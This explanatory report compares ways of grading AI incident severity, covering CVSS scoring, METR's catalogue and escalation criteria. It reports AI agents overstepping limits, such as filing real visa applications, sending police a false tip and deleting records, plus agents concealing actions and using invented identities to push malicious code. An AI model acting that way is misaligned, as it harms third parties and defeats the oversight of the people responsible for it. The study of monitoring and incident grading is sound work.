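Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg, that as of 6 December 2026 the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission publicly confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

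The Act exempts research, and in October lawyers questioned whether it covers incidents during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. If the lawyers' doubts are right, even a far more severe breach during a test could fall outside the law.

### Twenty visa applications

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a milder case. It had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August.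 The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

This incident is below every threshold in the table. It caused no injury, serious damage or obvious breach of anyone's rights, and it is hard to call submitting a public form a cybersecurity breach. On a harm scale like that of the MIT AI Incident Tracker, it would be negligible in most or all categories. But a developer would plainly want to investigate a model that files applications on a foreign ministry's website because its practice page is down.

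A week after the disclosure, three US federal agencies published voluntary guidance for companies that train or test advanced agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) calls such events "control incidents", which it defines as significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that breach the limits set by its operator. (NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency and CISA is responsible for civilian cybersecurity.) An event can qualify without causing harm or affecting anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of doing so.

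The Hugging Face breach is clearly a control incident under this definition. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like one too. Whether they qualify depends on whether they were "significant", which the definition leaves open. Under the guidance, severity depends on factors such as the actions taken and the degree of impact on systems. These factors conflict for the visa applications, because filing false applications with a government is a fairly alarming action but the impact was close to zero.

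Under this definition, whether an event is a control incident also depends on its cause. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. In the coding-agent case, the deletion would be a control incident if the agent acted on its own, but not if the badly written instruction told it to delete the records, even though the company lost the same data either way.

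NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to set up severity scoring for control incidents and near misses, but their guidance lists severity scores among the areas for future work. For now, each company has to design its own scale, so the same incident could be rated level 3 at one company and level 2 at another.

A shared scale may matter more if reporting becomes mandatory. Hoefer reports that in October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The instruction sets no evident minimum severity, so taken literally it would apply equally to one incomplete visa form and the Hugging Face breach.

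In another episode from Anthropic's disclosure, its Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide on 18 July while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the company for taking two months. Had the tip been reportable under SB 53, Anthropic might well have met a 15-day deadline, because the law's deadlines run from the developer's discovery of the incident. A developer that monitors its agents poorly therefore gets more time to report, and is more likely to miss incidents altogether.

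### METR's scale for agents that overstep

Scales of harm work badly for events like the visa applications, where the agent's behaviour is more worrying than its effects. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, grades the behaviour directly. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. It gives each case two separate scores:

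- Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope of its task.
- Deception covers the steps that it took to avoid detection or conceal what it had done.

Each axis has four tiers, which depend on how much oversight someone would have needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Higher up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. An LLM rater, Claude Opus 4.7, then places each incident within its tier. It scores overreach by how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing, and deception by how hard the deception would have been to discover reliably.

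With two axes, raters don't have to weigh concealment against overreach, as they would with a single grade. An agent that goes far beyond its task and reports this openly can score high on overreach and low on deception. Of the 44 incidents, 25 have elements of both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

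The counts don't measure how often agents behave this way. METR took 18 incidents from its own tests, where it picked the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating. Another 21 come from documents Anthropic published about its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic's share may be large only because it published more detail. METR also acknowledges that limited public information makes some incidents hard to grade, and that companies may have missed or withheld much worse ones. Seven incidents involve Claude Opus 4.7, so the model graded its own behaviour in those cases, although only within a tier.

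Most of the doubt on this scale will concern what the agent knew. The visa model knowingly exceeded its task if it understood that it was on a live government site, but it arguably didn't overreach at all in METR's sense if it took the site for another practice copy. The same goes for the coding agent. An agent that deletes a database through an honest misreading wouldn't belong in METR's catalogue, even if the company never recovered a record, whereas one that knew it had no permission and then hid the deletion would score on both axes, even if the backup restored everything. METR's scores and ratings of harm therefore can't substitute for each other.

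### Warning levels for loss of control

IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* instead grades how much evidence there is that AI systems are escaping human control. It lists seven indicators to watch for, such as deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. It then sets out six warning levels, numbered 0 to 5, although it describes them as five.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
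| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use, with consistent patterns across different deployments |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in a single case; evidence of strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Fundamental failure of control, with harm at scale and few ways to contain it |

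Most of these levels describe the state of the world. An incident is sporadic or part of a pattern only in relation to other incidents, so its level could rise later even if no one learns anything new about it. Gomez and colleagues' procedure for international escalation, by contrast, grades one event at a time.

In August 2026, IST applied the levels to the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's three cases of unauthorised access, and unsanctioned actions by agents during tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It placed them all at level 2 because the behaviour had moved from test environments into real systems and because the incidents pointed to the same indicator, unauthorised acquisition of resources.

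The published criteria support several other ratings. All the incidents began in evaluations, which suggests level 1, but that reading is weak because they affected outside systems. Models from two companies behaved similarly in different settings, which looks like the consistent pattern described in level 3.

Level 4 is also arguable. In the British case that IST finds most worrying, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. IST matches this case to three indicators (deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources), and three indicators in a single case is one of the criteria for level 4. Measurable harm is another criterion. The UK institute found no evidence of harm in the British case, but the Hugging Face breach imposed a cost on another company.

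Whether this amounts to level 4 depends on whether a case must meet all of that level's criteria or only one. The summary of the levels separates the criteria with semicolons and doesn't make clear which applies. If all are necessary, the incidents don't reach level 4, because they weren't widespread. If one is enough, the British case qualifies. IST doesn't explain why it chose 2 over 3 or 4, so someone applying its levels to another incident can't tell whether it followed a rule or made a one-off judgement.

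### The companies' own levels

It is unclear whether any large AI developer publishes a severity scale for its incidents, though companies very probably have internal ones. Sidhu and colleagues describe assigning severity levels as part of the initial sorting of alerts, since the level determines who deals with each alert and how fast. But they find no standard classification that providers share, and Matias and Zhang likewise write that no standards exist for AI incidents.

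Some published ratings are easy to mistake for incident grades. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, rates the dangerous capabilities of the company's models as "High" or "Critical". These ratings concern what a model could do, so a model rated "Critical" can still be involved in a trivial incident, and a much weaker one can contribute to a death.

Disclosures of actual incidents vary a great deal. IST notes that the accounts of the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's cases and the British tests differed in how much detail they gave, with the UK institute's the most thorough, and it asks what a standard form should look like. Without one, an outside rater has to judge severity from whatever each company chose to describe, and a company that discloses more may receive a more severe grade.

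## How software vulnerability scoring handles missing information

AI developers have no shared severity scale, but software security has had one for about twenty years. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws that an attacker could exploit, called vulnerabilities, from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, owns the system and publishes its rules. The rules include instructions for scoring a flaw when some facts are missing, which most AI incident scales lack.

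CVSS scores what an attacker could do with a flaw and takes no account of harm done. A flaw that nobody has exploited can score 9.8, much higher than one that thieves used to empty a company's accounts. Monetary losses and the number of customers affected are outside the system's scope. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that the score is not a measure of risk.

### How eight choices become a score

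The current standard is FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), but many software vendors and vulnerability registries still publish scores under version 3.1, according to Kaspersky's *All about CVSS*. Version 3.1 is easier to work through by hand because it uses a formula. An analyst first chooses a value for each of eight base metrics.

| Base metric in version 3.1 | What the analyst decides | Values |
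|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
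| Scope | Whether the damage can cross a security boundary | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality | How much protected information the attacker can read | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Integrity | How much data the attacker can alter | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Availability | How far the attacker can stop the system working | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

If the scope is unchanged, the calculation has four steps:

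1. Impact sub-score = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)
2. Impact = 6.42 × impact sub-score
3. Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
4. Base score = impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

Scores are always rounded up, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. A flaw with no impact scores 0. If the scope changes, the impact formula differs slightly, the constants for low and high privileges are larger, and the total is multiplied by 1.08.

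Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are "low", 4.0 to 6.9 "medium", 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and 9.0 to 10.0 "critical". Anyone who publishes a score must also publish its vector, a line of text that lists the value of every metric. For example, "AC:H" means attack complexity is high.

### How one doubtful metric moves a flaw across a band

Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw over the internet, without an account or anyone's help, and can then read everything, change everything and shut the system down. The impact sub-score is 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44, or 0.915, which makes the impact 5.873. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.887. The sum is 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8, a critical score.

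Suppose the vendor's notice doesn't make clear whether the attack works every time or only when the attacker happens to get the timing right. Version 3.1 rates an attack that depends on timing as high complexity. With that rating, the constant falls from 0.77 to 0.44, exploitability falls to 2.221, and the sum is 8.094. The flaw then scores 8.1 and is rated only high, although the attacker can do exactly the same damage.

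Other single changes to the same flaw have the following effects.

| Change | Sum | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.760 | 9.8 | Critical |
| Attack complexity is high | 8.094 | 8.1 | High |
| Attacker needs local access | 8.388 | 8.4 | High |
| Attacker needs a basic account | 8.708 | 8.8 | High |
| Attacker needs a user's help | 8.708 | 8.8 | High |
| Effect on availability is low | 9.338 | 9.4 | Critical |
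| No effect on availability | 9.064 | 9.1 | Critical |

If the attack turned out to be harder than assumed, this flaw could drop out of the critical band. It would stay critical even if any one kind of damage, such as shutting the system down, turned out to be impossible, because the first step of the formula gives less weight to each additional kind of damage. An analyst with an hour to spend on this flaw should use it to investigate the attack's complexity.

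The boundaries between bands are also less exact than the decimals suggest. The experts who maintain CVSS sorted real vulnerabilities into severity groups, then fitted the formula's constants to those groups with help from the consulting firm Deloitte & Touche. They accepted errors of up to half a point, so a combination they considered high can score as much as 9.3, which is in the critical band. NIST (2022) tested how well the equations match the maintainers' opinions, but had no independent measure of severity to test those opinions against.

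### What version 4.0 changed

Version 4.0 splits the attack complexity metric in two. Attack complexity now covers only defences the attacker has to get around, and a new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions such as lucky timing. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the old metric gave both the same penalty, although defeating a defence is much harder than repeating an attack until the timing works. Version 4.0 also divides user interaction into passive and active, and replaces scope with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems.

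A lookup table replaces the formula. The maintainers grouped the roughly 15 million possible combinations of metric values, including optional metrics, into 270 sets. Experts compared the sets, and their judgements were combined into a single ranking using the Elo algorithm, which is also used to rank chess players. Five members of the group of more than 30 then marked where they thought each severity band should begin, and the group used the average. A small adjustment ensures that, where possible, any change in a metric changes the score.

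Version 4.0 keeps the band names and ranges of version 3.1, but the scores within them have changed. The network flaw from the example, which scores 9.8 in version 3.1, scores 9.3 in version 4.0 if it doesn't affect other systems. Microsoft (2025) warned a security product's customers that switching to version 4.0 would probably cause a one-time change in their exposure scores. Version 2.0 had no critical band, so a score of 9.5 was rated high.

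### What happens when a metric is unknown

None of the base metrics has an "unknown" value. An analyst who can't tell whether an attack is simple or complex still has to choose one. Only the optional metrics, which adjust a base score for current threats or for a particular organisation's systems, have a "not defined" value. It usually has the same effect as the worst value.

CVSS version 3.1 has an optional metric called report confidence, which rates the strength of the evidence. If the vendor has confirmed the flaw, the score stays the same. The score is multiplied by 0.96 if researchers have published significant details but aren't sure of the cause, and by 0.92 if the reports conflict or the cause is unknown. Leaving the metric undefined gives the same score as selecting "confirmed".

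Report confidence therefore makes a poorly documented flaw look less severe, which mixes the strength of the evidence with severity. The effect is small, however. Setting confidence to "unknown", which signals doubt about whether the reports are valid, lowers the example's score by 0.7 points, compared with 1.7 for a change in attack complexity. The score falls from 9.8 to 9.1, which is still critical. Version 4.0 dropped the report confidence metric.

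Version 4.0 more consistently assumes the worst when information is missing. If no one fills in the metric for exploit maturity, the calculation treats the flaw as one that attackers already exploit or could exploit with ready-made tools. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, only 3% to 5% of catalogued flaws have known exploits, so this default is wrong for most of them. Version 4.0 also counts the metrics for how much an organisation depends on the system as high when they are left undefined, whereas version 3.1 counted them as medium.

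Defaulting to the worst case makes sense because the base score is only a starting point. The vendor publishes it for everyone, and each customer is then supposed to lower it using information about current attacks and its own defences. A customer who skips this step is left with a score that is probably too high.

### How bad a "reasonable" worst case is

The base score reflects a "reasonable worst case" across the places where people use the software. The consumer guide stresses the word "reasonable" and describes this case as a plausible, high-impact scenario rather than the worst one imaginable.

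Suppose, for example, that a software library for converting images has a flaw. Programmers build the library into many products, some of which pass it images from strangers on the internet, while others only open files on the user's own computer. An analyst who scores the library should assume that the images come from the internet and explain that assumption in the summary. The maker of each product should then score the flaw again for that product. If a product never uses the faulty part of the library, the flaw's score for that product is 0.

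A different rule applies to what the attacker might do next. Analysts should include only an outcome "which they are confident an attacker is able to achieve". The user guide gives two examples, both of which involve a flaw that reveals an administrator's password:

- In one, the attacker gets the password from a web server but may have nowhere to log in with it. The analyst should count only the loss of a secret.
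- In the other, the attacker already has an ordinary account on the machine and can log in again as the administrator. The analyst should count full control.

CVSS gives the higher score when it is unclear where people use the software, but not when it is unclear whether the attacker could take a further step. This difference is sensible because some customer very probably runs a popular library in the dangerous way, whereas the description of the first password flaw doesn't establish that a further step is possible.

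When a flaw affects several versions of a product differently, the vendor can publish a separate score for each version, provided it makes clear which score applies to which. If it publishes only one score, it must be the highest. This tie-break rule covers scores that are each correct for a different version, so it doesn't help an analyst who is unsure how to score a single version.

### The US database's policy

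NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws. NIST's analysts often have to score a flaw from a short public notice because the vendor has declined to publish the details. They assume the worst value for whatever is missing, so a flaw whose notice has no details gets the maximum score of 10.0. NIST already had this policy in 2020.

Under version 3.1, a flaw with unchanged scope can't score more than 9.8. Scoring a flaw 10.0 therefore means assuming that the attack is easy, the damage is total and the effects cross a security boundary. A flaw that NIST knows nothing about gets the same vector as one that researchers have confirmed to be as bad as possible, so readers can't tell the two apart from the vector. The report confidence metric could distinguish them, but the database provides only base metrics.

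The policy gives vendors a reason to publish more, since a vendor that thinks 10.0 is too high can supply the missing details and ask for a new score. It works only if someone has those details and a reason to share them.

The database now applies the policy to fewer flaws, because on 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every submission promptly (NIST, 2026). Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't clear a backlog that began in early 2024.

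NIST now prioritises certain groups of software flaws, including those that attackers are known to have exploited. It lists the rest as "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". Enrichment means adding details such as a severity score. NIST accepts that some of these flaws may be serious, and users can email it to request analysis of a particular one.

A flaw outside the priority groups whose submitter gave no score will now probably go unscored, where it would once have received a worst-case score. A missing score is less misleading than a 10.0 based on nothing, but readers can easily mistake "lowest priority" for "low severity". Anyone who counts critical flaws in the database also has to account for the many records from 2026 that have no score from NIST.

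### When the database and the vendor disagree

Many flaws have had two published scores because, until April 2026, NIST scored every flaw it analysed, even if the organisation that submitted it, often the vendor, had already scored it. NIST no longer routinely scores flaws that already have a score from the submitter, to avoid duplicated effort.

The two scores can differ even when both scorers follow their instructions. Suppose the vendor in the worked example knows that the attack depends on timing but doesn't publish this. The vendor scores the flaw 8.1. NIST, which has only the public notice, assumes low complexity and scores it 9.8. The flaw then appears in the same database record as both high and critical.

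Disagreements also arise from incentives and judgement. A vendor usually knows more about its own software than NIST does, but it also has a commercial reason to prefer a lower score. Trained evaluators can also disagree about a metric even when they read the same description.

NIST's announcement doesn't include figures on how often the scores differed or which was usually higher. The disagreements have also become harder to study since April, because NIST now provides a second score only on request, and people are most likely to request one when they doubt the first. A comparison based on those cases would probably exaggerate how often vendors and NIST disagree, while a count of all visible disagreements would fall simply because fewer flaws have two scores.

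### Decision trees and scores for AI flaws

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), maintained by the security centre CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, replaces the score with a decision. An analyst answers a short series of questions, such as whether attackers are already using the flaw and whether they could automate the attack, and the answers determine the action. In the version used by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the actions range from "track" (monitor the flaw) to "act" (fix it as soon as possible).

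When analysts using a decision tree can't answer a question, they can follow both branches. Often both lead to the same action, so they don't need to resolve the question. CVSS 4.0 instead produces a score, which changes with almost any change in a metric, so people can spend time arguing over a difference that wouldn't affect what anyone does.

Two organisations using the tree can properly reach different decisions about the same flaw, because they depend on the software to different degrees. That suits a team deciding what to fix this week, but it makes the results a poor basis for counting severe flaws across an industry.

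The two approaches can also be combined. CERT/CC has rebuilt CVSS 4.0 as a set of decision tables, which take the usual metric values and produce a band from low to critical. They give no numerical score, so nobody can read meaning into the difference between an 8.1 and an 8.3.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, has a project to adapt CVSS to AI, called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It starts from a CVSS score and accounts for features of AI agents, such as how independently an agent acts and what tools it can use. These features matter a great deal in AI incidents, but AIVSS still scores a weakness rather than the harm an incident caused. A coding agent with permission to delete live data is as dangerous before it has deleted anything as it is after a backup has restored the files.

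### What carries over to AI incidents

The coding-agent case shows why CVSS itself is unsuitable for grading incidents. There may be no flaw to score, because the agent had permission to delete records and no attacker was involved. If an analyst scored it anyway, the deletion would count as a loss of integrity, probably a high one. The backup would not change the score, since even version 4.0's optional metric for how well a system recovers does not affect it. The company's $400,000 loss would not change the score either, because financial losses are outside the scope of CVSS.

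The base metrics in CVSS don't cover injuries. Version 4.0 lets an organisation add a safety value if an attack could predictably cause at least a major injury, but the value is the same for one broken back as for fifty deaths. Even the OECD's broad classes can distinguish a disaster from a single death.

Assuming the worst when details are missing would seriously distort a record of past harm. Suppose a newspaper reports that an AI system "caused problems" at a hospital and gives no details. Under the vulnerability database's policy, this incident would get the highest grade, which means more than a million deaths on the expert survey's five-level scale. A software vendor might correct such a grade within days, but a hospital has little reason to correct an entry in an incident database it may never have heard of, so the grade could stay there for years.

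Some of the other rules would be useful with little change. The limit on speculation about an attacker's next step applies directly to incidents. If an AI agent publishes a password and there is no sign that anyone used it, the rater should grade the exposure but not the theft it might have allowed. The rule for libraries suits a fault in an AI model that many companies build into their products. The developer could rate the fault for a reasonable worst case, and each company could then rate what happened in its own product.

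The most useful practice to copy is publishing the vector along with the score, because others can then find the exact point of disagreement. The user guide accidentally illustrates this: its text describes the first password flaw as a loss of confidentiality only, but the vector printed below marks confidentiality as unaffected and availability as badly affected. A reader who had only the score of 8.8 couldn't see the mismatch. An incident record could likewise have separate entries for the records deleted, the records restored, the length of the interruption and the cost. Unlike the CVSS base metrics, each entry should allow "unknown", so that a rater who has no figure for the cost doesn't have to invent one.

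## Settling what is being rated

Raters often disagree about a severity level because they are rating different things. One rates a single deletion by a coding agent while another rates every deletion the agent has made, or one counts the records a company lost while another counts those it nearly lost. Much of this disagreement disappears if the people who run the scale write down in advance which events make up one incident, whether harm that nearly happened counts, and how sure a rater must be that AI was a cause.

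### Which events make up one incident

Paeth and colleagues found that some entries in the AI Incident Database have no clear start or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, it is unclear when the authorities began using the discriminatory algorithm. It is also unclear when the harm stopped, because many children of wrongly accused families went into foster care. A rater who counts harm only up to the last false accusation will mostly grade financial harm, while one who includes the next several years will also grade the separation of families.

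Disinformation campaigns cause similar trouble because they keep changing and spreading. A deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, attracted enough coverage to get its own entry. In other cases, journalists merge many small events into one story and leave out the details editors would need to separate them, so the editors record the whole campaign as one incident.

AI failures also repeat. A chatbot with millions of users can harm thousands of them in the same way even if it rarely makes mistakes. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed calling such repeats "variants". A variant has the same causes as a known incident, involves the same AI systems and produces similar harm. Editors can write one full record and attach the variants to it.

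The choice of unit can change the grade. Suppose a coding agent makes the same mistake at 41 companies, and each loses $400,000. On the expert survey's anchors, each loss is level 2 ($10,000 to $1 million), but the combined loss of $16.4 million is level 3.

A grouping rule can be short. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined three public databases to compare AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors. They counted each harmful event or ongoing episode, together with any later lawsuits or investigations, as one incident, which gave them 9,001 incidents.

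They dated each incident by when the harm began if the records gave that date, and otherwise by the date under which the database listed it. Where they knew both dates, the listing came a median of 117 days after the harm began, and for a quarter of these incidents the gap was at least 485 days. A database that doesn't specify which date it uses could therefore put the same incident in either of two years.

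*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes automatically linking each new report to similar incidents in the AI Incident Database, which can help editors find repeats. But editors still need a rule for deciding whether a match is the same incident, a variant or a new case.

### Harm to society

Some harm is hard to identify in any one person. Paeth and colleagues give the example of YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result of an election. It is unclear whether any viewer was harmed, but the effect on politics could still be serious. A rater who looks for harmed individuals would probably choose the lowest severity level, while one who considers the whole electorate might choose a much higher one.

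The database's editors include such cases, though they consider them perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. A severity scale also needs an explicit rule on whether harm to society counts. If it does, it should have its own category and anchors, because an anchor based on injuries or money will miss it.

### How sure to be that AI was a cause

Requiring certainty about the cause would exclude many incidents. Even a developer may not know what happened, since customers can customise its model or connect it to other systems. Paeth and colleagues conclude that people who record incidents need methods that work when this information is missing.

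*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires only that an AI system be "implicated" in the alleged harm or near harm. The database doesn't rule on every factual claim, and its editors are supposed to distinguish allegations from what the sources establish. Allmendinger and colleagues were stricter with the OECD's news-based records, which they screened for whether harm had occurred and whether an AI system had contributed to it.

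Either bar can work, provided that it only decides which cases to include and doesn't affect their severity grades.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

A test of the procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response shows how much depends on these choices. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, derived its eight criteria from AI regulation and from incident rules in other industries, such as finance and health. An assessor works through them in order:

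1. Was AI a causal factor? If not, discard the incident. If the evidence is weak or disputed, keep it provisionally and look for more.
2. Is the system in scope? The procedure excludes no field of use, but some laws exclude military systems, for example.
3. Does the incident call for immediate escalation? This applies if an AI system gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone took the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment, or if the developer can't confirm that it is able to correct the system or shut it down.
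4. Is the incident part of a pattern? If so, assess the related incidents together.
5. How severe is the harm? Escalate if it reaches level 4 or 5 in any one of the MIT tracker's ten original categories.
6. Does the incident cross borders? Escalate if harm has occurred in at least two countries, or if it is still spreading across borders and containing it requires action abroad.
7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? If so, escalate.
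8. Was there a near miss? Send an alert if the harm would have reached level 4 or 5 and the same failure could affect other developers or countries. Otherwise, discard the incident.

Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, chosen to cover a range of risks and test difficult cases.

| Incident | Severity | Result | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers' use of Claude Code for espionage | 4 | Escalated | 5, severity |
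| Sexualised deepfakes made with Grok | 3 as a group | Escalated | 6, borders |
| Exposed database on the AI agent platform Moltbook | 2–3 actual, 4–5 potential | Alert | 8, near miss |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | 3 in the main text, 4 in an appendix | Escalated | 6, borders |
| AI agent's public attack on a software maintainer | 2–3 | Alert | 8, near miss |
| Alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Not graded | Discarded | 1, cause |
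| Israeli military's AI targeting systems | 5 if in scope | Discarded | 2, scope |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a future school shooter | Not graded | Discarded | 1, cause |
| Influence campaign by Russian military intelligence | 4–5 as a group | Escalated | 5, severity |
| Russian campaign to contaminate AI training data | 4–5 as a group | Escalated | 5, severity |

Of the ten cases, five were escalated, two produced alerts and three were discarded. Grading the harm from a single incident decided only the espionage case. The other nine results depended on a decision about cause, scope, grouping or potential harm. The proportion of cases that depend on such decisions would probably be lower in an ordinary sample, and Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might judge some steps differently.

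Even the number of test cases depends on how incidents are grouped. Training-data contamination is part of the Russian influence campaign, but Gomez and colleagues assessed it separately because the harm arises in a different way. Merging the two would leave nine incidents and four escalations.

Two of the decisions to discard a case don't seem to follow the written criteria. Gomez and colleagues discarded the military case, potentially the most severe of the ten, as out of scope, but criterion 2 doesn't exclude any field of use. They also discarded the ricin case, in which nobody had established whether the suspect, a doctor, had used AI. Criterion 1 suggests keeping such a case while looking for evidence. If investigators had confirmed that AI helped him produce ricin, the case would have been escalated immediately under criterion 3. Gomez and colleagues ask whether such cases need a "hold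 for investigation" status, and they recommend a way to refer military cases elsewhere.

### Why the deepfakes and the psychological harm stopped at level 3

The psychological-harm case ran into the same problems as the deepfakes. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale can't combine those scores. Its descriptions of level 4 also rely on tangible outcomes such as deaths and financial losses, and there is no comparable count for emotional dependence or a distorted sense of reality.

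The scale also does not account for who was harmed. AI Forensics found that nearly 10% of the deepfake content it recovered showed minors in sexual activities, yet the harm to these children received the same severity level as the harm to adults. Gomez and colleagues would raise the severity when victims belong to a vulnerable group.

The psychological case is also hard to grade because it is unclear how many people were harmed. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional dependence, but this figure doesn't establish how many of them the chatbot harmed. The appendix that rates the case 4 cites the figure together with reports of deaths and hospital admissions. On the expert survey's anchors, a few dozen deaths would be level 3, so the higher rating seems to depend on counting many of the 500,000 users as harmed.

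The MIT tracker's newer categories for psychological harm and child sexual exploitation could help only if their upper levels have anchors that a rater can apply to distress.

### What grouping changed

A single deepfake with one victim would probably not have met any of the criteria for escalation. As a group, the images met criterion 6 because they had led to regulatory investigations in twelve jurisdictions. The group's severity was still only 3, so grouping changed the result mainly by establishing harm in several countries.

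Grouping related incidents raised the severity rating of the Russian influence campaign. The AI Incident Database lists the campaign as four separate incidents, which Gomez and colleagues rated together at 4 or 5. Someone who read the entries separately could easily have missed the connection.

Under criterion 4, incidents belong together if they share a root cause and occur within a time window that depends on the type of cause. The window is about 30 days for a technical cause, such as the same model or dataset, and about 60 days for a contextual one, such as similar companion apps used by similar people. It is about 90 days when different models independently show the same behaviour, such as flattering users' delusions, because patterns across companies take longer to notice.

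These groups are much broader than the AI Incident Database's variants, which must involve the same AI systems. Broad groups suit a team looking for emerging dangers. For a severity record, the narrower definition is safer, because a group covering every chatbot that flatters its users could grow almost without limit.

### Objections to grouping

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the same facts can appear as one serious incident or ten thousand minor ones, so grouping can look like a way to produce whatever severity a rater wants. Keeping every event separate is also a choice, and it makes widespread harm look minor. A database can reduce the problem by keeping the individual records, linking them and grading the group separately, so that anyone who disagrees with the grouping can count again.

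Time windows can also separate related incidents. In the Russian case, each new incident had to fall within the window of the previous one, or the chain would break. The procedure has no way to reopen an expired window when later evidence connects older incidents. EU rules for financial firms use a longer window of six months, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A public database has less need for a window, because it isn't used to decide whether to mobilise several governments within days. Its editors can regroup old incidents whenever new evidence appears, provided they record the change.

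Grouping also requires information that often isn't available. Gomez and colleagues cite a finding that more than a third of recent incidents can't be attributed to a known developer, so nobody can check whether they involve the same model. The OECD's monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and later articles may appear as a separate event. A group can therefore be incomplete, so its severity rating is better treated as a minimum.

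The most difficult objection concerns harm that never stops, such as psychological harm from chatbots. This harm has no clear beginning or end, and chatbots are available almost everywhere. Once assessors have identified it, it will always meet the test for crossing borders, so it would remain escalated indefinitely. Gomez and colleagues propose copying how banks monitor fraud. Banks expect some losses and respond when losses exceed a set tolerance. Similarly, an unusual rise in harm from chatbots would count as the incident.

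This would require a shared measure, which doesn't yet exist. OpenAI's estimate covers about 0.07% of weekly users. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations for signs that its model was distorting people's beliefs, values or actions, and found severe potential for this in fewer than 1 in 1,000. OpenAI counted users while Anthropic counted conversations, and they were looking for different problems.

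Grouping does help when the cause is uncertain. It may be impossible to know whether one person would have become delusional without a chatbot. But with enough cases, researchers can compare how often delusions develop among people who use chatbots in a particular way and among people who don't. Gomez and colleagues recommend such comparisons in addition to judging each case.

### Actual and potential harm

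The Moltbook case received two ratings because the exposure was dangerous but apparently brief. Security researchers got into the database in less than three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million tokens, codes that give software access to an account. Someone with the tokens could have impersonated AI agents, some of which had permission to use financial instruments. The researchers told Moltbook, which secured the database within hours.

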